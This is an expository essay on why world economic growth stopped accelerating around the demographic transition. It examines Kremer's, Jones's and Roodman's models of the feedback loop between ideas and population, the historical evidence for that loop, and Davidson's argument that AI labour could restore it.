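# Why economic growth stopped accelerating: the demographic transition and the loop between ideas and population

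## Davidson's explanation and the growth model behind it

Economic growth is the rise over time in the value of what an economy produces. Economists measure that value as gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and as gross world product (GWP) for the whole world. GWP is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. It can grow because there are more people or because the average person produces more. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so GWP grew almost entirely because there were more people.

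Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied a series of GWP estimates running from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At those rates the world economy doubles in roughly 2,300, 230 and 23 years. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than six thousand years and the next about five hundred. This acceleration seems at odds with the steady growth of the frontier, the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest income per person. In the United States, which represents the frontier here, income per person has grown at about 1.8% a year since 1870, doubling every forty years or so. The Great Depression of the 1930s is the only real break in that trend.

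Growth at a constant percentage rate, like that in the American series, is exponential, and each doubling takes as long as the one before. In accelerating growth, which the literature calls super-exponential, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Simply extrapolating the long GWP series gives growth of 30% a year within a few decades, while extrapolating the American series gives another century of growth at 2%.

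Part of the contrast comes from what each series measures. GWP growth includes population growth and catch-up by poorer countries, which kept raising the world figure until about 1960, long after growth at the frontier had levelled off. But growth in American income per person also sped up through the nineteenth century before settling at a steady rate, so there is a real change at the frontier to explain.

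### The argument in five premises

Tom Davidson studied the puzzle as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. It wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to rule out a very large effect of AI on growth this century. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that a single change explains both patterns: in the late nineteenth century, extra output stopped leading to extra people.

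The explanation depends on what Davidson calls accumulable inputs, which are inputs to production that increase when output increases. Capital (machines, buildings, equipment) is always accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Population is accumulable where food is scarce, because a bigger harvest keeps more children alive. Technology then becomes accumulable indirectly, through population, if more people have more ideas.

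Suppose an economy has one input, which grows because people reinvest a fixed share of output in it. If doubling the input exactly doubles output, investment also doubles and the growth rate stays the same. If output less than doubles, growth slows. If output more than doubles, investment rises proportionally more than the input and growth speeds up. Acceleration therefore requires increasing returns to the accumulable inputs, meaning that doubling all of them more than doubles output.

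Ideas make that possible. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), the economist Paul Romer described technology as a non-rival good, one that any number of people can use at once without using it up. Two factories cannot use the same lathe at the same time, but they can use the same design for one. If every factory and its workforce were duplicated, output would double without any new ideas, because the new factories could use existing designs. If the stock of ideas also doubled, making each factory more productive, output would more than double.

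Land weakens this effect a little because nobody can copy it. If land earns a third of output, labour earns the rest and technology raises output one for one, then doubling people and technology on the same land multiplies output by 2 to the power 5/3, or about 3.2, which is still well above two.

In the companion post *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson gives an invented example of how growth then accelerates. Suppose every hundred new ideas let the population double. A small early population needs 3,000 years to think of the first hundred. Twice as many people need only 1,000 years for the next hundred, and once the population has doubled again, the hundred after that take 300. In this ideas feedback loop, more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people produce more ideas.

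Set out as premises, the whole argument runs:

1. Economic growth accelerated over the thousands of years before about 1880.
2. The ideas feedback loop drove that acceleration.
3. The demographic transition, the fall in death rates and then in birth rates as countries grow richer, cut the link from output to people. From about 1880 people in the richer countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose.
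4. Without that link, the feedback that remains, through capital and technology, is too weak to make growth accelerate.
5. AI labour, meaning AI systems and robots that can replace human workers and that people can multiply by spending output on them, would restore the link.

The explanation also needs premise 4, because capital and technology could still accumulate after 1880. If the returns to those two had been high enough, growth would have kept accelerating even with small families. Falling fertility explains the end of the acceleration only if people were the indispensable input to the loop.

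Most of this explanation is older than Davidson's report, which credits the earlier work. Michael Kremer stated the first four premises in a 1993 article, and Charles Jones built a fuller version in 2001. Davidson mainly added the comparison with other growth models and the extension to AI. The mathematics comes from Kremer and Jones.

### Kremer's model of the loop

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* starts from two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until income per person falls back to a subsistence level. The second is that each person has some chance of inventing something useful, so a larger population invents more. Because ideas are non-rival, an invention takes the same resources to make however many people use it.

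Write Y for output, A for the level of technology and L for the number of people, with the amount of land fixed and set to one. Output is

Y = A·L^α

where α is labour's share of output and 1 − α is land's. Dividing by L gives income per person, A/L^(1−α). More people on the same land pull it down and better technology pushes it up. If income stays at subsistence, these two forces must balance, so feeding 1% more people takes (1 − α)% more technology. Kremer puts land's share at about a third at most, because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually take less than half the crop and even very poor economies do some work other than farming. With that figure, every 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people.

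New ideas arrive according to

dA/dt = δ·A^φ·L^λ

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) governs what happens when more people look for ideas at the same time. With λ = 1, twice as many people find twice as many ideas. It falls below 1 if they duplicate each other's work, and rises above 1 if a crowd allows more contact and specialisation, as the economist Simon Kuznets thought cities did.

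The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. At φ = 1, a fixed number of people raises technology by a constant percentage each year. At φ = 0, they add a constant absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the existing total. Below 0, the absolute amount shrinks too. Kremer rules out values above 1 because the growth rate of technology would then rise faster and faster, even with a constant population. Growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, but it did not rise by another 1.5 points in the twentieth.

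Dividing the ideas equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ·L^λ/A^(1−φ). The numerator says that more people speed technology up; the denominator says that each further percentage gain is harder than the last. Subsistence ties A to L, since A must be proportional to L^(1−α). Putting that in for A leaves population alone on the right-hand side:

growth rate of population = constant × L^(λ − (1−α)(1−φ))

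If the exponent is positive, a larger population grows at a faster percentage rate, so growth accelerates. If it is zero, growth is exponential. If it is negative, growth slows as the population rises.

The condition for acceleration is therefore λ > (1 − α)(1 − φ). For φ below 1 this is the same as

λ/(1 − φ) > 1 − α

and the left-hand side is the quantity that economists call the returns to research, r: the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Growth accelerates when r exceeds land's share. An extra 1% of people need (1 − α)% more technology to feed them, and they eventually produce r% more. When r is the larger number, people more than pay for their own keep in ideas, and the surplus feeds still more people. (Solved for α, the condition is α > 1 − λ/(1 − φ). One line of Davidson's technical appendix has (1 − λ)/(1 − φ) on the right, which is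 a slip, as the line before it shows.)

Take land's share as 1/3, λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. Then r is 2, six times what the condition asks for. The exponent is 1 − (1/3 × 1/2) = 5/6, so doubling the population multiplies its growth rate by 2^(5/6), or about 1.8. A population growing at 0.1% a year would be growing at 0.18% by the time it had doubled, and at 0.32% after the next doubling. Other values of φ, with the rest unchanged, give:

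| φ | Returns to research, r | Effect of doubling the population on its growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | × 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | × 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | × 1.6 |
| −1 | 1/2 | × 1.3 |
| −2 | 1/3 | no change |
| −3 | 1/4 | × 0.8 |

The loop between ideas and population still accelerates growth even if ideas get harder to find at every step, as long as φ stays above −2.

L is the number of people who share a pool of ideas, which for recent centuries means the population of the world. The model therefore gives no reason to expect populous countries to grow faster than small ones. Kremer points out that Belgium got rich because it had the skills and institutions to use what others invented, not because it invented a lot of technology itself.

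Adding people to the same land makes each person poorer, and poorer people may invent less, which might be why some very populous countries have produced little research. Kremer calculates that if land's share of output is a third, a sudden increase in population from outside the model lowers total invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Over the long run, however, population grows because technology has improved, so income per person does not fall, and neither does each person's chance of inventing something.

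### How the loop breaks

In the accelerating version of Kremer's equation, the population reaches infinity at a finite date, so something must interrupt the acceleration. In the third part of the article, Kremer shows that the loop between ideas and population can do this without an outside cause.

The modified model lets population grow gradually, instead of jumping at once to the number the land can feed. Income per person then rises slowly. With land's share of output at a third, population would have to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income constant. But technological growth keeps speeding up, so population growth would have to keep speeding up too, and in the model only higher income makes that happen.

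Kremer assumes that population growth rises with income among the poor and falls with income among the rich. He takes the reasons for the fall from earlier economists. They include the spread of education and the higher value of parents' time, especially women's, when wages are high. Once income passes the level at which population growth peaks, the population no longer grows fast enough to absorb the gains from technology. Income per person then rises faster and families get smaller, which makes income rise faster still, without any outside shock. The world's population growth has followed this rise and fall. According to Roodman, it peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since dropped by half.

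Jones's 2001 model uses household decisions to explain why population growth rises and then falls as incomes rise. People divide their time between producing goods, doing research and raising children. At very low incomes, births barely exceed deaths. As income rises, fewer people die, and a family can earn its subsistence in fewer hours, which leaves more time for children, so population growth rises. At still higher incomes, an hour away from work costs so much in lost wages that people choose to have fewer children. Births then fall faster than deaths, which are already low, and population growth slows. In a 2000 model by Oded Galor and David Weil, population growth falls in a similar way, but because rapid technological change makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them better.

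What happens to technology after that follows from the same ideas equation. Suppose population growth settles at a steady rate n. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the numerator in δ·L^λ/A^(1−φ) grows as fast as the denominator, which requires λ·n = (1 − φ) × the growth rate of technology. Rearranged:

growth rate of technology = λ/(1 − φ) × n = r·n

With r = 2 and population growth of 1% a year, technology grows at 2% a year, however large the population becomes. Income per person grows at about 1.7% a year (2% minus a third of 1%), because each person has less land as the population grows. Models in which ideas get harder to find and steady growth needs a steadily growing number of researchers are called semi-endogenous growth models.

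The exponents φ and λ are the same before and after the transition, so the acceleration can end without research becoming any harder. Before the transition, faster technological progress raised n, which sped up progress again. Afterwards, n depends on what families want, and more output no longer raises it. The change can be gradual. Kremer expects technology to keep speeding up for a while after population growth peaks, because the people born during the boom are still having ideas.

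In Jones's model, fertility would have reached a limit even if people had never come to prefer small families. Each child takes a fixed amount of a parent's time, and that time is finite, so population growth has a maximum rate however rich people become.

The model explains the steadiness of modern growth less well than it explains the end of the acceleration. Jones sets a minimum rate of population growth by assuming minimum birth and death rates, and this makes technology grow at a constant rate. If population growth, n, instead gradually falls towards zero, so does the growth rate of technology, r·n.

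## Did population growth drive faster growth before 1880?

For falling fertility to have ended the acceleration, a growing population must have helped cause it. Growth must also have been speeding up for thousands of years, rather than only once, around the Industrial Revolution.

### Evidence for a long acceleration

Kremer used estimates of world population from one million BCE to 1990, covering 37 periods, and found that the percentage growth rate of population rose roughly in proportion to its size. If technology had improved at a steady pace regardless of population size, that growth rate would have stayed constant. Three alternative sets of estimates also showed faster growth at higher populations, as did separate series for Europe, China and India.

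Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, ran a similar test on GWP, using a model that leaves room for chance. Its core is

growth rate of GWP = s·Y^B + δ

where Y is GWP, s is a constant and δ is a small, constant rate of loss. Random shocks then push growth up or down, and their effects last. An epidemic that delays an invention, for instance, also holds back everything that would have built on it. As with the exponent in Kremer's equation, growth accelerates if B is above 0. At B = 1 the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, which is the pattern Kremer found for population.

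Roodman estimates B at 0.55 for the years since 10,000 BCE, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of GWP raises the growth rate by about 46%, because 2^0.55 is 1.46. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, so the model fits them quite closely. He gets much the same B from population data as from GWP, and it is about half of Kremer's figure.

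### How much of the data is guesswork

Historians estimate population in the early millennia from a few ancient censuses and from how many people each kind of farming could feed. Their world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but because they have copied and adjusted one another's figures, this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if the estimates were independent. In a database built for climate modelling, the estimated uncertainty is ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE.

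Output is even harder to estimate. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world income per person for the years 1, 1000 and 1500, and for various later dates. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 per person a year, then fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. The earliest GWP figures are therefore population estimates multiplied by an assumed income. Assuming that income follows population probably gives the wrong result for the Black Death. In Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, although average income in Europe is thought to have risen after the plague.

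The economist Bradford DeLong had instead filled the gaps by inferring income from population growth. His method implies that income rose by about a fifth between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's later estimates show a slight fall.

To see how much such errors matter, Roodman divided the oldest GWP figures by about 2.7, with smaller changes to later ones, and in a second test multiplied them by the same amounts. B moved only to 0.49 and 0.62, respectively. Switching to DeLong's series lowered it by less than 0.1. Growth in 5000 BCE was also far slower than it is today on any plausible estimate, so bad data are unlikely to have created the overall acceleration. But these checks move all the old figures in the same direction, so they do not test for errors at particular dates, which could make a gradual rise look like a series of jumps or hide real jumps.

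### A gradual rise or a few jumps

On the step-change view, the growth rate rose once, around the Industrial Revolution, rather than rising smoothly over millennia. Some versions add an earlier jump when farming began. According to Davidson, most papers on very long-run growth emphasise a structural change around the Industrial Revolution. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel proposed a version in which the growth rate rises gradually to its new level between 1500 and 1900.

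Kremer argues that growth was already accelerating before industry. Population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. But the first average includes five thousand years in which population hardly grew at all. From 5000 BCE to the year 1, the same estimates give 0.071% a year, almost exactly the rate of the next sixteen centuries. Shorter periods show how uneven growth was:

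| Period | World population at the start (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 | 0.06% |
| 1000–200 BCE | 50 | 0.14% |
| 200 BCE–1000 CE | 150 | 0.05% |
| 1000–1600 | 265 | 0.12% |
| 1600–1800 | 545 | 0.25% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.59% |

A typical population between 1000 and 1600 CE was about 24 times as large as one between 5000 and 1000 BCE. If growth were proportional to population, it should have been 24 times as fast in the later period. If it were proportional to population raised to the power B, with B at 0.55, it should have been about six times as fast. It was only about twice as fast, although the Mongol conquests and the Black Death slowed it. Davidson thinks the data are uncertain enough that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE.

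Much of the evidence for acceleration therefore comes from the two ends of the series, when farming began and after 1500. Kremer found that population size significantly predicted growth in samples ending at any date after 4000 BCE. But those samples begin a million years ago, so a single jump at the start of farming could produce the same result. Davidson refitted Roodman's model to shorter series, starting at various dates from 10,000 BCE to 1800, and each time it predicted that growth would keep accelerating. All of those series include the nineteenth century, however, so they cannot show whether growth was accelerating before industrialization.

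Garfinkel mainly criticized the claim that growth was proportional to size. Roodman replied that B only has to be greater than 0, not equal to 1, for growth to accelerate. That is correct, but the population figures between 5000 BCE and 1600 fit a B of 0.55 poorly too. Roodman also accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes.

Davidson cites a 2002 model by the economists Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott as an example of the step-change view. It shows how growth could jump without the loop. In the model, production at first depends heavily on land, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Technology improves at a rate set outside the model. Once it is good enough, firms find it profitable to switch to methods that need less land, and growth rises.

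In that model, population does not affect the pace of invention. Growth would stop accelerating once the switch was complete, whatever happened to family size, so the demographic transition would explain little of why the acceleration ended.

Roodman's model also underpredicts growth in the nineteenth century. When it predicts each date from earlier data alone, actual GWP in 1820, 1870 and 1913 is above the 90th percentile of its predictions. Three misses in a row in the same direction suggest a lasting change, but the model assumes that each period's shocks are independent of the last period's. Something besides the size of the economy was probably raising growth. Kremer suggests that research became more productive, either because society changed or because a group of related inventions came together. Jones's 2001 model matches the sudden rise in living standards better when it includes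 improvements in institutions such as patents and property rights, which increase researchers' share of income.

These explanations are compatible with the loop, since a growing population and better institutions could both have sped up invention. But if they are right, the loop caused only part of the rise in growth just before 1880, the rise that the demographic transition is supposed to have ended.

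### From output to people

The loop requires that extra output supported extra people. The best evidence that it did is that income per person changed little while population grew. Maddison's figures put world income per person at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Over the same period, population rose from 170 million to 425 million. Gross world product roughly tripled, and about five-sixths of that growth came from having more people. Income per person did rise by a quarter between 1000 and 1500, so population growth did not absorb every gain, but the loop only requires that it absorbed most of them.

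Earlier GWP figures cannot be used to test this link. Roodman's series assumes a subsistence income at the start and makes later income follow population, so any match with Malthus's theory partly reflects those assumptions.

Europe's recovery from the Black Death is also consistent with the theory. In the estimates Kremer uses, Europe had 79 million people in 1300, 60 million in 1400 and 81 million in 1500. The survivors had more land each and probably higher incomes, which would have helped them raise more children. But the population could also have recovered simply because fewer people were dying of plague.

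DeLong found a more direct relationship in later data. From the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, world population growth was about one percentage point higher for every extra $1,165 of income per person. Roodman doubts that this relationship can be projected back to ancient times, because by the nineteenth century the world was already leaving the subsistence conditions that Malthus described. Income per person and population growth both rose over most of the period, so something else, such as better medicine, may have contributed to the pattern.

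### From people to ideas

World totals alone cannot show that more people produced more ideas. Better technology can support more people, so technology and population would rise together even if population had no effect on invention. Kremer therefore compares regions that had no contact with one another.

When the last ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Nobody knows how many people each region had, but Kremer assumes they all began with similar technology and with populations proportional to their land area. If more people have more ideas, technology should then have advanced faster in the larger regions, whereas land area should make no difference if the pace of technological progress doesn't depend on population.

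By 1500, the five regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. If every order were equally likely, this one would have a 1 in 120 chance of occurring.

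Population density followed a similar pattern. The Old World had 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Estimates for Tasmania range from 0.018 to 0.074, so it may have been more densely populated than the mainland. Kremer points out that more than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has fairly good conditions.

The 1-in-120 figure shows that the ranking is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not show that population caused it. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia. That alone might explain why Australians did not develop farming. A larger landmass is also likely to contain more useful species, so five regions are too few to separate the advantage of having more species from the advantage of having more people.

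The model fits the ranking better than the sizes of the gaps. When Kremer set its simplest version to match the Old World's density in 1500, it predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the actual figure. Kremer suggests this may be because farming there was a group of related inventions, each making the next easier. That would again mean progress came in a burst rather than accelerating smoothly.

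Archaeological finds show that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability, which the availability of domesticable species cannot easily explain. A small, isolated population may therefore lose skills as well as invent fewer of them. Kremer's equation leaves this out, since it lets technology grow slowly but never decline. Kremer accepts that adding such losses to the model could let a small society stagnate or die out, but thinks this matters little for the world as a whole.

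Britain's early history also suggests that contact with a larger population mattered. Rising seas separated Britain from the rest of Europe around 5500 BCE, and it fell behind technologically. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE. Kremer considers this weaker evidence because Britain was never as isolated as the other regions.

Even if larger populations produced more ideas, those ideas may not have been what allowed population to grow. Kremer suggests that some early growth came from people settling new land, and Garfinkel argues that new ideas were not the main driver of growth before the Industrial Revolution. As an account of the whole period since the ice age, Garfinkel's view is hard to reconcile with the regional figures. In 1500 the Old World supported nearly 190 times as many people per square kilometre as Australia, and farming must account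 for much of the difference. But one great invention can produce such a gap without a steady flow of new ideas between 5000 BCE and 1600, when the population estimates show the least acceleration.

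## Did falling fertility end the acceleration?

If falling fertility ended the acceleration, growth should have stopped accelerating when families began to shrink, or somewhat later, and it would have kept accelerating if families had stayed large. We can test the first prediction with historical dates, but testing the second requires a model of how economies would have grown if fertility had not fallen.

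### The dates

Davidson dates the transition to about 1880, but French families had begun to shrink about a century earlier. France had only a small part of the population that shared Europe's ideas, so its early fertility decline could not have ended the loop by itself.

Growth at the frontier levelled off at about the same time. Davidson compared the United States, England and France, and found clear acceleration in series starting in 1700 but almost none in series starting in 1900. England fits the fertility explanation less well, because growth in its total output has been roughly constant since 1800, apart from a step up after the First World War. The first country to industrialize may therefore have stopped accelerating long before its birth rate fell.

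In the United States, the fall in fertility and the start of steady growth may be too close together for the first to have caused the second. Children born in 1880 could not have invented much before about 1905, so smaller families should have affected research about a generation later. Yet American income has grown at a steady rate since 1870, ten years before the supposed cause. Even if we date the steady growth from 1900, it began a few years too early.

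World figures point to a much later break. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster published an equation for accelerating population growth that fitted the past closely and reached infinity in 2026. Scott Alexander (2019) points out in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* that population left that path the next year. The time the world economy takes to double also stopped falling around 1960. One reader objected that Alexander's chart exaggerates the break because its horizontal axis counts years back from 2020, and counting back from 2100 brings the latest points closer to the old trend. A chart that plots doubling times against the size of the economy avoids this problem and still shows the break.

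GWP growth has been slower still since about 1970. From 1990 to 2019, GWP was repeatedly between the 20th and 30th percentiles of what Roodman's model predicted from earlier data. The shortfall is mild but long, measured by how much the economy grew during it. The world economy grew 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020 without speeding up, compared with only 1.7-fold during the pause between 200 BCE and 1000 CE.

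The explanation fits these later dates only if it includes catch-up growth. In poorer countries, population growth and the adoption of existing technology both sped up after the Second World War. That raised GWP growth without speeding up progress at the technological frontier, because those countries did little frontier research. The slowdown after 1970 is also partly arithmetic. World population growth has halved since the 1960s, which takes about a percentage point off GWP growth even if people have as many ideas as before.

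Dating the break to 1880 therefore means counting only people in the richer countries. If everyone in the world had contributed equally to invention, as in Kremer's model, technology should have kept accelerating until well after 1960. Alexander reasonably points out that most modern inventions come from a few advanced countries, whose populations levelled off earlier than the world's. But the explanation then uses the world's population for ancient history and only the advanced countries' populations for the twentieth century.

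The American and British populations kept growing throughout the twentieth century, only a little more slowly than before, but higher incomes no longer led people to have more children. That change is enough to end acceleration, though technology still grows at r times the rate of population growth. If the population shrank, each generation of researchers would be smaller than the last, and technology would approach a ceiling. Charles Jones worked out that case in 2020.

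### Did ideas become harder to find?

The main rival explanation is that research became less productive. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. They studied a range of industries, products and firms, and everywhere they looked, research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. For example, doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to Nintil, a research blog, Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund later applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar pattern.

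The 18-fold rise in chip researchers is less damaging to growth than it sounds. Spread over four decades, it is only about 7% a year, while density that doubles every two years grows at about 35% a year. Each 1% gain in density therefore took about 0.2% more researchers, so r was about 5. The estimate of r is far lower for the American economy as a whole. Across eighty years of data, Bloom and colleagues put φ at −2.1, assuming that twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas (λ = 1). That makes r about 0.32, so each 1% gain in technology took about 3% more research.

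A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right word, since the answer depends on the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues ask whether a researcher still produces the same percentage gain. Chip researchers have become more productive if their output is measured by the absolute number of transistors added. But the benchmark doesn't affect the comparison with land's share, which depends only on r.

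Could this explain the end of the acceleration? Jones chose φ = 0.5 in 2001 because it matched the long historical record, so perhaps φ fell to about −2 in the twentieth century. Davidson asks what would have happened if it had fallen that far but extra output had still produced extra people. In Kremer's model, the answer depends on land's share of output:

| Land's share of output | Effect of doubling the population on its growth rate, φ = 0.5 | The same, φ = −2.1 |
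|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | × 1.8 | × 0.98 |
| 1/5 | × 1.9 | × 1.3 |
| 1/10 | × 1.9 | × 1.6 |

If land's share is a third, the acceleration disappears, because r is now just below that share. But a third is Kremer's high-end figure and comes from farming economies. Davidson elsewhere uses a tenth, which is more realistic for an industrial country. With that share, growth still accelerates strongly, and φ would have to fall below −9 to stop the acceleration.

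If population no longer depends on output and instead grows at a constant rate, the same model gives exponential growth for any φ below 1. Davidson concludes that losing the link between output and population mattered more than research becoming harder, since removing that link changes the pattern of growth at both values of φ.

That conclusion needs qualifying, because population can only grow so fast. Von Foerster estimated that it can at most double each generation, or grow about 3% a year. With r at 0.32, even that rate would eventually give technological growth of only about 1% a year. The acceleration would therefore have ended fairly soon even if families had stayed as large as possible.

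Incomes would have risen too, because with land's share at a third, technology improving by more than 1% a year raises incomes even if the population grows at 3%. The researcher Paul Christiano, whose ideas Alexander draws on, suggests that England began to escape subsistence around 1650 for this reason. Falling fertility may have ended the acceleration sooner and lowered the rate at which growth settled, but the acceleration would have ended even without it.

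### Growth without extra people

Premise 4 was that capital and technology cannot make growth accelerate by themselves. Kremer's model cannot test this, because it has no capital and only people do research. In Roodman's fuller 2020 model, output funds research directly, so a richer economy can do more research even with the same number of people. Capital and technology can then increase each other.

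Whether falling fertility ended the acceleration depends on φ_A, the counterpart of φ in a model where output is the input to research. Suppose capital earns 40% of output and land earns 10%. If population grows with output, growth accelerates as long as φ_A is above −9. If population grows independently of output, growth accelerates only if φ_A is above about −0.67. Breaking the link between output and population therefore ends the acceleration if φ_A is between these two values, but not if it is higher.

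Roodman's estimate from data since 10,000 BCE is 0.2. At that value, growth should have kept accelerating after 1880, however few children people had. Davidson has three replies:

- More than a century of steady growth at the frontier is strong evidence that φ_A is now lower than 0.2.
- Using only data since 1000 CE, Roodman's method gives −1.3, and using the American data from Bloom and colleagues it gives about −3. At both values, the broken link is enough to end the acceleration.
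- The long-run estimate may include one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research, which would make the returns to research look higher than they were.

The first reply is partly circular. Its evidence that φ_A must be low is that growth was steady, but premise 4 relies on a low φ_A to explain why growth became steady. If φ_A was 0.2 before 1880 and below −0.67 afterwards, the acceleration ended only because research also became harder. The second reply is better, because φ_A could have been −1.3 both before and after the transition. But that estimate uses data since 1000 CE, which include the steady growth of the twentieth century, so it is not fully independent of that growth either.

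A model that Davidson adapts from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones leads to a similar conclusion. Factories and laboratories use capital as well as people. If capital's share is 40% in each, capital and technology can accelerate growth by themselves only when φ is above a third. The twentieth-century estimate of −2.1 is far below that, but the 0.5 that Jones matched to the long record is above it. So Davidson's claim that it makes no difference whether φ is 0.5 or −2 holds only if research needs no capital. Otherwise, the demographic explanation partly depends on its main rival, because ideas must be hard enough to find that capital cannot replace the missing people.

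### The extra researchers

A low r also implies too little growth. With r at about a third, population growth of 1% a year gives only 0.33% growth in technology. As economies get richer, they also accumulate capital, which raises growth in income per person to about 0.5%. American income per person grew nearly four times as fast.

Research effort made up the difference by growing much faster than population. If capital earns 40% of output, raising income per person by 2% a year takes about 1.2% growth in technology. At an r of 0.32, research effort must then grow by about 3.7% a year. Population growth of 1% supplies little more than a quarter of that growth.

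John Fernald and Charles Jones reached a similar result in 2014. They attributed 58% of American growth since 1950 to the rising share of people doing research and 20% to better education, which leaves about a fifth for everything else, including population growth. Their calculation uses the same kind of growth model, so it does not independently confirm the result. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues estimated in 2013 that more than 20% of the rise in income since 1950 came from better use of talent, as women and black Americans entered professions that had excluded them. Their estimate overlaps with the other figures, so the percentages cannot be added. The frontier also expanded to include countries such as Japan, whose researchers added to the common pool of ideas.

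These figures weaken the demographic explanation. Smaller families slowed the growth in the number of people available to do research, but the number actually doing research rose faster than any population could. If r had been 2, as it is when φ is 0.5, research effort growing at 3.7% a year would eventually have raised technology by more than 7% a year. Growth stayed level both because each gain took much more research and because families were smaller.

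Part of the old loop also continued. Richer societies no longer had more children, but they could afford to educate more of them and employ more as researchers. Unlike population growth, this cannot continue indefinitely, because the share of people doing research cannot exceed 100%. Economic growth should therefore slow once the share stops rising. In 2017 Peter Kruse-Andersen used a semi-endogenous model to project average growth in income per person of only 0.45% a year until 2100, even before allowing for slower population growth. The slowdown in American growth since about 2000 is consistent with this prediction but could have other causes.

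### Why growth stayed level

Even if growth had to stop accelerating, it did not have to remain steady for more than a century. New knowledge gives researchers better tools, but it also uses up the easiest discoveries. If the number of researchers is fixed, growth stays constant only when φ, which measures the net effect, is exactly 1. At 0.9 growth gradually dies away, and at 1.1 it accelerates without limit. The economist Robert Solow wrote that "you would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect a similar coincidence in another growth model.

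Semi-endogenous models avoid this problem because they give steady growth for any φ below 1, provided that the number of researchers grows at a steady rate. Population growth is a natural explanation for that steady rate, since people reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Davidson therefore puts the probability that population growth ultimately explains the recent exponential growth at about 75%. That seems high, because population growth accounted for perhaps a fifth of American growth after 1950. A temporary rise in the share of researchers accounted for most of the growth, and these models don't explain why that rise kept growth so close to 2%.

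Galor and Weil's 2000 model gives a more direct reason for stability. In it, rapid progress leads parents to have fewer but better-educated children. The extra education speeds up progress at first, but eventually the smaller population slows it down. If progress becomes too slow, the return to education falls and parents have more children again. Falling fertility thus ends the acceleration and then helps keep growth steady.

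The model depends on birth rates recovering when growth slows. Davidson doubts they will, because the United Nations expects population growth to keep falling throughout the century. In the basic version, a constant population also keeps raising technology at a constant percentage rate, which Bloom and colleagues' results contradict.

In Pietro Peretto's *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020), growth can stop accelerating without a change in fertility. Research spending by existing firms would make growth accelerate, but new firms keep entering and spread the spending more thinly. Davidson suggests how this could produce steady growth. When technology doubles, starting a firm costs twice as much, so people start firms only if each one can earn twice the revenue. If firms spend a fixed share of revenue on research, each also spends twice as much on it. Technology then improves by twice the absolute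 amount, which is the same percentage as before.

This requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, although a few large companies dominate many industries. The model also implies that output would reach infinity in finite time if new products were banned. It may still contain a hidden coincidence. Peretto told Davidson that growth would not be exponential if firms' fixed costs rose in proportion to technology to the power 0.9 instead of technology itself.

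In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Robert Gordon attributes the fast growth of the century after 1870 to inventions such as electricity, indoor plumbing and the internal combustion engine. These inventions transformed daily life, but a country can install running water only once. This could explain why growth slowed after 1970, when most households already had them. It is less helpful for explaining the end of the acceleration, because American income growth had stopped speeding up before most of these inventions reached ordinary homes.

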